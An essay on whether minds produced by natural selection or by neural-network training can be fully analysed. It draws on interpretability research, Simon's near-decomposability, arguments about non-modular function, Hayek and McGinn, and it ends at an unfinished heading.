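# Whether evolved and artificial minds can be fully analysed

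## What it would mean to analyse a mind fully

Nobody designed brains or artificial neural networks part by part. Natural selection shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and an automatic training procedure shapes a neural network in anything from seconds to months. Both processes act on how well a system performs, not on whether an investigator could later follow what goes on inside it, so there is no general reason to expect tidy parts with one job each. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether anyone could completely explain a mind that came about this way, and they disagree partly about what "completely" means.

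AI researchers often compare their subject to biology. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) likens the difficulty of understanding language models to the difficulty biologists face. Evolution has simple principles but very intricate products, and the same seems to be true of the algorithms that train language models. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes the researcher Naomi Saphra adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In her version, nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of gradient descent, the usual training algorithm.

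### Selection, training and the parts of a network

In natural selection, heritable variants become more common in a population when their carriers leave more offspring. Programmers can run the same process in a computer with a genetic algorithm. As Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe it in *Understanding non-modular functionality*, the computer starts with random candidate solutions, scores each one on a task, pairs the best, splices their "genomes" together, makes occasional random changes, and repeats the round many times.

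In animals, selection shapes the brain only indirectly. Genes steer development, and learning then alters the connections between neurons, the cells that carry signals. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, estimate that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits of information, most of which has nothing to do with the brain. Much of what an adult knows, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, has to come from the world. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a fruit fly's nervous system about 130,000, and that of the roundworm *C. elegans* 302. A connectome, which is a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, does not by itself give the strength or timing of those connections.

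An artificial neural network consists of simple mathematical units, which researchers also call neurons. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the answer on. The weights are stored settings that stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers the units produce, called activations, change with the input.

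Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights by measuring its error, or loss L, on some examples, calculating how the loss would change if each weight w moved slightly, and replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Repeating this many times lowers the loss. Selection tries out variants across a population with no advance indication of which will help, whereas gradient descent computes a helpful direction for every weight in a single network at once. Neither process requires anyone to design the resulting behaviours. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that developers design the rules of training and not the particular behaviours that emerge.

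A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. The standard way to test this is ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. In a small language model, OpenAI researchers found a circuit of a few units that closes a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit still did this after they deleted the rest of the model, so it was sufficient for the task. Its connections were also necessary, because the model failed at the task without them. Work of this kind belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

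Researchers who study artificial networks have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene anywhere at any time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a biologist knowing the precise reactions in every cell of the body. Yet understanding has remained elusive, which they call the strange paradox of interpretability. This suggests that having all the facts about a system is not enough to have analysed it.

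### Four standards of full analysis

A household thermostat is simple enough to show the different things a full analysis could be. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees. It switches the heating on when the room cools to 19 and off when the room warms to 21, but the heating responds five minutes late each time. The room warms by 6 degrees an hour while the heating is on and cools by 2 degrees an hour while it is off.

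One standard is a working copy that behaves as the original does. For the thermostat, any box that switched at the same temperatures would do. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose to meet this standard for a whole animal, the worm *C. elegans*, by measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs and assembling the results into a simulation. They would call the project a success if the simulated worm behaved as real worms do, and as variably, under a range of conditions, stimuli and perturbations.

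It is easy to make a perfect working copy of a trained network by copying its file of weights. Lillicrap and Kording begin with such a network, for which the description is complete, yet nobody they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already raised the puzzle that someone who knew all of a network's connections, the dynamics of each neuron and the whole history of its training would still have to work out what it meant to understand the network.

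Copies also differ in how much of the original's internal process they reproduce. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that yield the same outputs as a model from explanations whose intermediate steps match the model's own. A thermostat with a digital sensor can behave like one with a bending metal strip, even though the two sense temperature differently.

Questions like that lead to a more demanding standard, an account that answers what-if questions. The philosopher James Woodward made these central to the theory of explanation, arguing that an explanation must show how the outcome would have changed had the conditions been different, not only that the outcome was to be expected (Woodward 1997). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The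 pills do not explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them either. Someone who knows that the thermostat's strip bends as it warms, and that the bending breaks an electrical contact, can predict that a hot lamp placed next to it would keep the heating off and let the room go cold. A copy built only from a year's records of room temperature and heating would get this wrong.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, develop Woodward's idea into a theory of understanding. They define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences, so a person understands more the more of these inferences they get right, and the more precisely. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that people show this ability when they control, predict and explain things, and that the feeling of understanding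 is a poor guide to it. He cites experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues, in which people rated how well they knew the workings of various devices, tried to explain them in detail, and then rated their initial knowledge again. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the same illusion, partly because they have no expert answer to check themselves against.

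A what-if account can be full only with respect to some range of changes. Hooke's law, for example, describes how a spring stretches up to the point where it breaks. It would be hard to account for every conceivable change even to a thermostat. A full account also requires that the what-if questions have answers. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen argue that they do only where a system is modular, meaning that a change to one part has limited, traceable effects on the rest. This property is close to what Herbert Simon called near-decomposability.

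It is less clear whether running a simulation counts as answering a what-if question. Someone who alters one weight in a copied network and runs it again has found out what that change does. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept that the person and the model together understand, because together they get the inferences right. They also distinguish understanding a thing with a model from understanding the model itself, and a researcher may understand the thing without understanding much of the model. Kuorikoski (2009) argues in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* that much of the dispute about simulations arises because people fail to separate real understanding from the sense of understanding.

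The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposes a quantitative standard. It wants researchers to explain a system's performance by deducing a number for it from the system's structure, rather than by testing the system on many samples and counting the successes. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. For the thermostat, the estimate starts from the delay, which makes the room overshoot to 21.5 degrees and then sink to about 18.8. In each cycle of about 107 minutes, the room spends 20 minutes warming from 19 to 21 degrees and 60 minutes cooling back to 19. The thermostat therefore keeps the room within a degree of its setting 75 per cent of the time, and the delay accounts for the entire shortfall.

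ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, includes one with ten weights that is trained to pick out the smaller of two numbers. Its answer depends on the difference between two outputs, and ARC's researchers showed that this difference follows a simple linear formula in each of several wedge-shaped regions of possible inputs. In most of the wedges, the formula always gives the right answer. In two of them, it compares the inputs with a slight bias of about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the numbers are nearly equal. The researchers deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of trials. ARC also has a stricter test for "full understanding", called surprise accounting. Hilton (2026) proposes in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* that a target on the way to completely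 understanding the largest models should be deductive estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

The last standard concerns the person doing the analysis. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if someone can consider the whole model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the test and notes that cognitive load strictly constrains it. For Lipton, size decides whether a model passes. A compact neural network may pass where a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules fails, even though people tend to think of trees and rules as transparent. The thermostat passes easily, since anyone can keep two temperatures and a delay in mind.

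A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Running ARC's ten-weight network by hand takes a dozen multiplications, so it is simulatable, but someone could do them repeatedly without learning that the error rate is 1 in 13,000 or why. The opposite is also possible. ARC hopes eventually to have algorithms produce mechanistic estimates for large models, and concedes that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this, since the result need not be something a person can follow. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) timed people as they simulated small models by hand and answered what-if questions about them. They answered the questions much faster than they could simulate the models, and simulating even a small neural network sometimes took them more than half an hour.

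### Three kinds of limit

The claim that nobody can fully analyse a mind may mean that no analysis exists. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe the extreme case, a system in which every local change sets off so many others that no representation would let a finite reasoner keep track of them. A milder claim is that an analysis exists but cannot be made short. Lillicrap and Kording point out that three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact way to express the value of a position in Go. They suspect that human-level competence in general is closer to Go. Mechanistic interpretability depends on their being wrong about this, at least for artificial networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call its central conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks cope with new cases.

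An analysis may also exist but take too much computation to find. If a network can perform a task, it has a smallest circuit that performs it, because it has only finitely many subsets of units. But a network of 300 units has 2^300 subsets, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one at a time. Whether a better search could find the smallest circuit without checking them all is a mathematical question.

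Finally, investigators may find an analysis that is too complex for them to understand. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen note that if working memory holds about seven items, that limits how complex an inference a person can make unaided. The limit depends on the investigator and their tools. A notebook raises it, a computer raises it much further, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that a future superhuman AI might understand networks that no human ever will. Neither better tools nor a more capable investigator would help if no analysis existed.

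Which limit applies can depend on the standard. Suppose the shortest correct account of a network runs to a million lines. A person with a computer might use it to answer what-if questions. If that is the standard, an analysis exists, though it is too long for a person to understand unaided. By Lipton's standard, there is no analysis. The evidence from philosophy, mathematics and experiment should therefore be sorted by both the standard it concerns and the kind of limit it supports. A theorem about how much computation it takes to search for circuits doesn't settle whether a short explanation exists, and a failure to simulate a worm may only mean that the measurements are missing.

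## Arguments from the structure of evolved systems

Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems in nature consist of parts within parts, because systems built that way evolve much faster than others. He added that this structure makes them easier to understand, which is a reason to expect that people can analyse evolved systems. Other writers think that selection tends to make a system's parts depend heavily on one another, and some conclude that selection can produce designs no unaided person could understand.

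Simon called a system complex if it has many parts whose interactions make it hard to work out what the whole will do, even for someone who knows the properties of every part and the laws of their interaction. He used "hierarchy" to mean any system made of subsystems that are themselves made of smaller subsystems, whether or not one part controls another. For example, organs are made of tissues, and tissues are made of cells.

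### The watchmakers

Simon introduced his argument with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so when he answers the phone he loses only the unit he is working on.

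Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but his chance of completing each one without a call is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

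That figure is about twice what it should be. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, gives a correct derivation, which he credits to Tom Leighton. If the probability of a call at each step is p, a watchmaker needs T = 1/(1 − p) attempts on average to add the last part to a unit of k parts. Each attempt requires the other k − 1 parts to be in place, so the expected number of steps for the whole unit is S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1), which gives S(k) = [1/(1 − p)^k − 1]/p. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,174, a ratio of 1,973. How fast the ratio grows matters more than its exact value. A watch with 2,000 parts would take Tempus about 54 billion steps, while Hora's work would roughly double.

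Simon concluded that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends heavily on whether there are stable intermediate forms. Nobody has to plan these, since stable forms last long enough to become components of something larger. He made a similar point with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who had to find the whole combination at once would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If the safe were faulty and each dial clicked at its correct setting, the thief would need only about 500, because each dial could be set separately.

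Simon admitted that the assumptions behind his estimate were not very realistic. The parable also explains only why a complex system might start out as separate units, not why the units would stay separate. It applies even less directly to a trained network, which has all its parts from the beginning and does not fall apart when someone interrupts training.

### Near-decomposability

In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Simon gives the example of a building perfectly insulated from the outside. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature at first varies from cubicle to cubicle, each room will have an even temperature after a few hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at almost the same temperature.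 An investigator can therefore study each room separately over the first few hours, and then use one thermometer per room to track the remaining temperature changes.

To define near-decomposability exactly, Simon arranges the rates of heat flow between cubicles in a square table, with cubicles from the same room next to each other. All the large numbers then fall in blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε. He notes that very few conceivable systems have a table like this and that their number depends on how small ε must be, so near-decomposability was a matter of degree from the start.

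Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and that this greatly helps people understand it. *Simon on complexity* (2013) quotes him as adding that important systems that are complex but not hierarchic "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen attribute to him the stronger claim that finite minds can understand only nearly decomposable systems. His own wording allows for partial understanding of a system that is only partly decomposable.

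Paul Cilliers, who wrote the introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, thinks it is a little optimistic to suppose that complex systems are nearly decomposable. Some connections cut across the hierarchy, and because these connections are nonlinear, their effects are hard to predict in any general way. A weak connection can matter a great deal if a small input is enough to switch a component from one state to another.

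### Decomposition and localisation

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson developed Simon's idea into an account of how scientists discover mechanisms. As Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen summarise it, investigators first distinguish the things a system does and choose one to explain. They propose simpler operations that would together produce it. They also divide the system into physical parts, then try to match each operation to a part that carries it out. If they can't, they may have chosen the wrong operations or parts, or misdescribed what the system does, and they revise accordingly.

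A system can be easy to understand even if no single part performs one of its functions, as a mechanical thermostat shows. Keeping a room at 20 degrees seems to involve sensing the temperature, comparing it with the setting and switching the heating on or off. A metal strip does the sensing and an electrical contact does the switching, but no part does the comparing. Turning the dial changes the distance between the contact and the strip, and the comparison consists in that distance, so a search for a part that compares would fail.

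The right operations for a mind are much harder to guess. Psychologists have proposed that working memory, the ability to keep a few items in mind, includes a "phonological loop" that rehearses speech sounds and an "episodic buffer" that combines information from different sources. According to Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, we provisionally understand working memory if we can infer how it would change if one of these components changed. That is possible only if the components are fairly independent. If weakening the phonological loop changed how every other component worked, nobody could infer the result from a description of the loop.

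### How selection makes parts depend on one another

The geneticist François Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes things out of whatever is lying around. An engineer works to a plan, with materials and machines made for the purpose, whereas selection can only modify or combine what already exists. Jacob repeats an account in which lungs began in fish that lived in stagnant pools and swallowed air, absorbing the oxygen through the wall of the esophagus. Fish with a larger absorbing surface had an advantage, and pouches in the esophagus gradually became lungs.

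Jacob's molecular examples bear more directly on whether evolved systems can be analysed. Blood clotting, inflammation and the part of the immune system called complement each depend on a chain of about ten proteins. The first protein cuts the second, a product of that reaction cuts the third, and so on. Some fragments from one chain also play a role in another, or in a completely different process. Biologists could not have predicted these connections from the purpose of each chain. Jacob wrote that all they could do was detect, purify and analyse such molecules. He also described the human brain as new structures laid on top of old ones, like a jet engine added to a horse cart. Neuroscientists have since largely abandoned the theory of brain evolution he relied on.

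Jacob's examples are better evidence that evolved systems are hard to guess than that they are hard to understand, since biologists could describe the reactions in a paragraph once they had traced them. Jacob thought that complex objects needed analysis at every level, and he credited molecular biology's success in explaining heredity to researchers who studied the molecules and the whole bacterial cell at the same time.

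*Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) takes up the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between three kinds of system. In an aggregate system, a property of the whole is a statistic of the parts, as the mass of a heap of sand is the sum of the masses of its grains. An electronic oscillator is a composed system. None of its components oscillates alone, but an engineer who has studied each one in isolation can work out that the circuit will oscillate and at what frequency. Evolved systems are harder to analyse, since their parts have evolved together and it may be hard even to decide what the parts are.

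Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen note that Levins and Wimsatt also reply to the parable of the watchmakers by arguing that specialisation works against strict modularity. A part that can rely on another to do some job no longer needs to do that job itself, and may lose the ability. For example, mitochondria, which supply cells with most of their energy, descend from free-living bacteria, which were stable units before they became part of a larger system. Mitochondria can no longer live on their own, and most of the genes they need are now in the cell's nucleus. Hora's units might likewise start out independent and lose that independence after long enough inside a watch.

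Wimsatt adds that parts can look more independent than they are. Several genes may each contribute a fixed amount to the colour of an animal's eyes, but only if the animal has eyes, and having eyes depends on many other genes. Concluding that such contributions are always independent would be like concluding that a curve is straight because a short stretch of it looks straight.

The philosopher Andy Clark pointed out that designs produced by genetic algorithms often contain feedback loops between levels of processing. Feedback makes it difficult to assign an operation to one part, because each part's activity is both a cause and an effect of the activity of the others. These designs also often leave some of the work to the environment, so no internal part corresponds to that work. This second difficulty can be addressed by studying a larger system, although that gives the investigator more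 to analyse. Wimsatt points out that when an explanation in terms of a system's own parts fails because the behaviour depends on context, an explanation of a larger system that includes the context may succeed.

### The argument from non-modular function

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen use these difficulties to argue that selection can produce designs beyond unaided human understanding. They start from the what-if account of understanding. To answer what-if questions about a system, a person needs a representation whose modularity matches the system's. Suppose a model shows part A affecting only part B, when in fact changing A also alters how C responds to D. Someone who uses the model to predict the result of changing A will get it wrong, however precisely they make the change.

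They then argue that selection can produce systems in which side effects of this kind are everywhere. Their evidence is a simulated can-collecting robot whose evolved strategies were so entangled that it was nearly impossible to infer what changing one would do. A person cannot understand the system if no representation would let them keep track of the side effects.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and Modularity*, stress that the argument, if it succeeds, shows that selection can create such designs, but not that the human mind is one of them. They think the extent of modularity in human cognition is hard to estimate.

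Because the argument uses the ability to answer what-if questions as its standard, it can establish only limited conclusions about full analysis. Even if nobody could say what each part of a non-modular system contributed, a working copy could behave exactly as the original does, and a mechanistic estimate of the system's performance could be correct. The argument also mainly concerns questions about changes to the system's parts. Someone may be able to predict how an animal will react to a new food without knowing what would happen if a particular neuron died.

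It is less clear that answering what-if questions requires modularity. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen argue that it does because predictions go wrong when a change has effects that the representation leaves out. But a representation that included those effects would give the right answers even if every part affected every other. It would just be longer. A table by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, which Wimsatt discusses, indicates how much longer. It gives the number of equations needed to predict how a population will evolve. Suppose that ten genes, each with two variants, affect how well an organism reproduces. If the genes contribute independently and their variants combine at random, ten equations are enough. If it matters which variants occur together in a sperm or egg, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and biologists need 1,023 equations (the frequency of the last combination follows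 from the others). Each equation also has more terms.

Interactions between parts make questions about a system take more work to answer, but do not by themselves make them unanswerable. Except where nobody could represent the side effects at all, the argument supports only the weaker claim that some systems have no short analysis. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen come close to accepting this when they allow that a person working with a computer could understand such a system.

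A single convincing example would show that selection can produce non-modular function, but it would have to lack modularity at every level of description, because Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen say that causal understanding is impossible only when no level is modular. They examined the robot's individual rules and the larger strategies they could recognise in its behaviour, but there might be a better description that they did not think of. For example, it would be hopeless to follow a gas molecule by molecule, yet its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to answer many questions about it.

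Nobody can settle whether a system is modular at some level by trying every description of it. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten parts into groups, and the most useful variables may not correspond to groups of parts at all. This makes it very hard to show that a system is non-modular at every level, and it is also a reason not to assume that a suitable level will be found.

Some questions can no longer be answered after moving to a higher level. With one thermometer per room in Simon's building, nobody could predict what would happen in a cubicle in the first minutes after someone switched on a heater there. For evolved systems, Wimsatt recommends using several partial descriptions, each dividing the system into parts differently, and then working out how the variables in one affect those in another. He warns against what he calls a functional localisation fallacy, which is to find one way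 of dividing a system revealing and conclude that the resulting parts are all that matter.

Modularity also comes in degrees, which weakens the conclusion further. Wimsatt describes how to measure it by checking whether a system behaves as if its parts were independent, to within a set tolerance much like Simon's ε. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen themselves require only some degree of independence. A person who treats a partly modular system as fully modular will therefore answer some what-if questions correctly, answer others approximately and get the rest wrong. Stronger interactions between the parts will cause more errors, but nothing in the argument establishes a point at which understanding ends.

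### Recurring patterns in biological circuits

Much of the case for optimism comes from systems biology, the study of how genes, proteins and other components of living things work together in networks. The biologist Uri Alon and his colleagues looked for what they called network motifs, small patterns of connections that occur much more often in these networks than they would if the connections were random.

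In a feed-forward loop, gene X activates gene Y, and X and Y both act on gene Z. In a common version, Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. Y's product takes time to build up, so if X is active only briefly, Z never switches on. If X stays active, Z switches on after a delay, and when X stops, Z stops at once. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. A biologist who finds this pattern in an unfamiliar network already has a good hypothesis about what it does.

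In their conference paper, Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept that modular organisation seems to be the rule in the networks that control metabolism and gene activity, and that the functions of motifs are easy to recognise. Experiments also point to modularity, and *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post, gives several examples. Subunits of proteins keep their function when researchers fuse them to other proteins. Researchers can make bacteria follow different chemicals by exchanging receptor circuits, and can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating specific genes. Biologists can answer such what-if questions about evolved systems because the effects of each change are limited enough to trace.

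Selection might also favour modularity. Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that modular subsystems may be able to adapt independently, whereas changing one part of a non-modular system may harm other parts. Wimsatt likewise argues that evolution depends on traits being able to vary fairly independently, and that the way cells divide to form sperm and eggs helps make this possible. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen mention two proposals that treat modularity as a by-product, one of specialisation in gene activity and the other of selection against dense and long connections. They also discuss experiments by Nadav Kashtan and Alon in which simulated evolution tended to produce modules when the goals varied in a modular way.

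McKay (2018) studied a problem designed to encourage modularity and found that modular solutions were relatively rare or absent. However, successful non-modular solutions could often be made modular by removing links between modules. In those cases the removed links did nothing useful, and an investigator could have understood the task without them.

Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinkerer also gives some support to the optimists, since a tinkerer reuses parts. New genes mostly arise as altered copies of old ones, and Jacob notes that all vertebrates are built from at most about 200 types of cell. Knowing what a component does in one place therefore helps a biologist understand it elsewhere, although it may have acquired a new function there.

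Recognising a network's motifs is not enough to analyse it fully. Each of the three connections in a feed-forward loop can either activate or repress its target, which gives eight versions, and the loop's behaviour also depends on whether Z needs both inputs or only one. A diagram that shows only which genes are connected omits these details. Signals from the rest of the network can change the loop's behaviour too. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also doubt how much we can learn about cognition from existing models of evolved modularity, because most involve tasks such as simple categorisation or logic, which don't require navigating an environment.

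### Whether people notice only decomposable systems

Simon worried that nearly decomposable systems might seem common only because they are the ones people notice. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen consider this hasty, because people have no trouble picking out systems that appear not to be decomposable, such as their robot and possibly ourselves. This reasonably answers the worry that such systems escape observation, but people can notice a system without understanding it.

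Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept that people may be psychologically biased towards seeing hierarchy where there is none. Saltzer suggests the weather as an example, saying that meteorologists model it as a hierarchy to make the model tractable, not because it is a good model. Wimsatt finds a similar bias in the way scientists choose between theories. Independent parts lead to simpler equations, so scientists tend to regard whichever parts look most independent as the natural ones. Standard models in population genetics, for example, assume that the number and arrangement of genes on a chromosome never change. This excludes the duplications and inversions that would reveal how much the arrangement matters.

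This objection applies less to network motifs, because researchers can count them across a whole network instead of picking examples they already understand. But the patterns they count usually have only three or four components, and a search for small patterns cannot show how much of a network's behaviour depends on large ones.

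## Arguments from the limits of the investigator

A mind might have an analysis that people could never reach because of the kind of minds they have. Some writers think that a brain is too complex for another brain to explain in detail. Others think that humans lack the necessary concepts, or can study living things only by leaving out most of their complexity.

### Explaining something as complex as oneself

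In *The Sensory Order*, his 1952 book on psychology, the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished explaining the principle on which something works from explaining it in detail. Many people know in principle how a clock turns its hands at a constant speed, but this doesn't let them predict how fast a particular clock will run. People can usually add detail to an explanation until it fits the case they care about, though sometimes this is impractical. A physicist with a complete theory of how waves form would probably never be able to predict the shape of one wave at one spot on the ocean. Hayek thought there was also an absolute limit to explaining the human brain, whose workings people could only ever explain in principle.

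He held that explaining a thing means building a mental model of it, and that building a model is an elaborate kind of classification. He then tried to prove that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects. He measured an object's complexity by the number of headings that apply to it, and a classifier's complexity by the number of kinds of object it can tell apart. Ten yes-or-no headings, for example, give 2^10, or 1,024, possible kinds. A classifier that builds models must be even more complex, because it must also represent how each element would behave in other situations. He concluded that explaining a human brain in detail would take a more complex brain, which could not explain itself either.

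The counting argument shows that a device with 1,024 different responses cannot have a separate response for each of the 2^1,024 ways of dividing 1,024 kinds of object into two groups. But to explain a particular classifier, an investigator needs only a description of how it divides the objects, and that description may be short.

Hayek gives the example of a calculating machine that shows numbers up to 999,999,999. It can perform far more calculations than it can count, since 500 million different pairs of numbers add up to that highest number alone. Yet a child who has learned to add and carry can predict the result of any of those additions, because one rule covers them all. Hayek wrote that an explanation enables people to say which elements a result depends on and how the result would change if one of them changed. That is close to Woodward's standard of answering what-if questions,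 and a person can meet that standard over a wide range without representing every part or every case.

How far an account of a brain can be compressed is an empirical question. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that human-level competence has no compact description. If they are right, Hayek's conclusion may be true of brains, but his proof does not establish it.

The proof also covers only what people can do with the brain alone. A person and a sheet of paper with ten yes-or-no marks can together be in 1,024 times as many states as the person alone. By Hayek's measure, then, a person with a notebook is more complex than a person without one, and a group of colleagues is more complex than any one of them. Hayek accepted that people who knew the principle of the brain might build a machine that fully reproduced its action and predicted what it would do. He compared this to building a calculator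 to solve problems that nobody has solved.

Hayek also argued that a complete explanation of how our minds represent the world would have to include a representation of that representation, and so on without end. This doesn't affect a scientist who studies somebody else's brain, and self-description need not be endless anyway, since programmers can write a program that prints its own complete text. He further argued that nobody can fully explain even one mental process separately, because its relations to all the others make it what it is. That would be a serious obstacle if all the relations mattered equally. If a few mattered much more than the rest, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, an account of one process could still be approximately right. Lewis (2017) finds that Hayek's opposition to reductionism draws on emergence, the idea that organised wholes have properties of their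 own, but not wholly consistently.

The argument shows only that a brain cannot store every detail of an equally complex brain unless it can compress the detail or keep some of it elsewhere. In practice, people reach their limits much sooner. The argument does not rule out a human brain explaining the 302 neurons of a roundworm, but nobody can keep track of that many neurons in their head.

### Cognitive closure

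The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), places the link between the brain and consciousness among the mysteries. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans are closed to that property.

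McGinn imagines a mind that can form concepts only by copying what it has perceived. It could never think about atoms, so it could not explain anything that depends on them, though it might notice that there was something to explain. He believes humans are in a similar position with consciousness. People can observe their conscious states through introspection, but not how those states depend on the brain. He also argues that understanding a theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation would require understanding what that experience is like. Since humans cannot form a concept of the experience, they seem unable to grasp the theory.

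This argument is about consciousness, not the mechanics of behaviour. Even if McGinn is right, a biologist could trace every step by which an echo makes a bat turn, and still have no idea why any of it involves experience. Chomsky suggested that the causation of behaviour might always be mysterious to humans, but McGinn regards consciousness as a qualitatively different level of mystery. Closure might not be limited to consciousness, however. Jerry Fodor's review in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, sets out the further claim that the difficulty with consciousness extends to intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things. Cognitive science relies heavily on intentionality to explain what people do.

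Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses being unable to discover or state the true theory of consciousness with being able to state it but never finding it intuitive. They argue that his evidence, which is largely bafflement, supports only the second possibility. Physicists are already in that position if quantum mechanics is true. Few of them can picture a particle in two places at once, but they can use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave. Vlerick and Boudry claim to have shown only that this argument for closure fails, not that humans can understand everything. McGinn holds both that a naturalistic solution exists and that humans cannot find it. Demircioğlu's *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* argues that these claims are consistent with each other, but that McGinn's reasons for the second are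 incompatible with the first.

The comparison with quantum mechanics works better for a strange theory than for an enormous one. Physicists can draw conclusions from Schrödinger's equation because they can write it down and work with it. If the true theory of a brain had a trillion terms, people might be able to store it correctly yet need a machine to infer anything from it.

### Biology fitted to limited minds

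In *Instrumental Biology, or The Disunity of Science* (1994), the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg argues that physicists and chemists can discover laws that reveal the structure of nature, whereas biologists can only develop tools for coping with it. He attributes this difference to the complexity that natural selection produces and the limits of human cognition.

Dupré (1995), in *Review of Rosenberg's "Instrumental Biology or The Disunity of Science"*, reconstructs Rosenberg's argument as starting from the claim that selection responds to what a structure does, regardless of how it does it. For example, birds, bats and insects all have wings, but their wings differ so much inside that a physical definition of "wing" would be a long list of alternatives. Rosenberg thinks that most biological categories are like this, and that the lists are too long and complicated for human minds. Things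 with the same function but different structures also behave unreliably as a group, so biologists should not expect exact laws about them. Psychology is worse off, because mental states depend on the nervous system in the same complicated way that the nervous system depends on physics.

Rosenberg accepts one universal biological law, a sufficiently abstract version of the theory of evolution. It assigns every organism a number for its fitness in a particular environment. But people can hardly ever apply the law, because the number depends on so many genetic details and environments change constantly.

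Dupré agrees with many of Rosenberg's premises but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Rosenberg assumes that universal physical laws fix everything that happens in an organism, even though nobody can follow how. Dupré replies that physicists have confirmed those laws accurately only in carefully controlled circumstances, and that extending them to everything complex is a leap of faith. He sees the limits of biological knowledge as evidence against Rosenberg's assumption. On his view, biologists' categories need not be crude substitutes for a truer physical account. Rosenberg later wrote a book defending reductionism in biology.

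Even if Rosenberg is right, his argument counts more against general laws than against the analysis of individual systems. Someone can find out exactly how one bat's wing works without a law that covers all wings. But a biologist who had fully analysed one fly's brain might still have to start again, at least in part, with the next fly.

### What neuroscience leaves out

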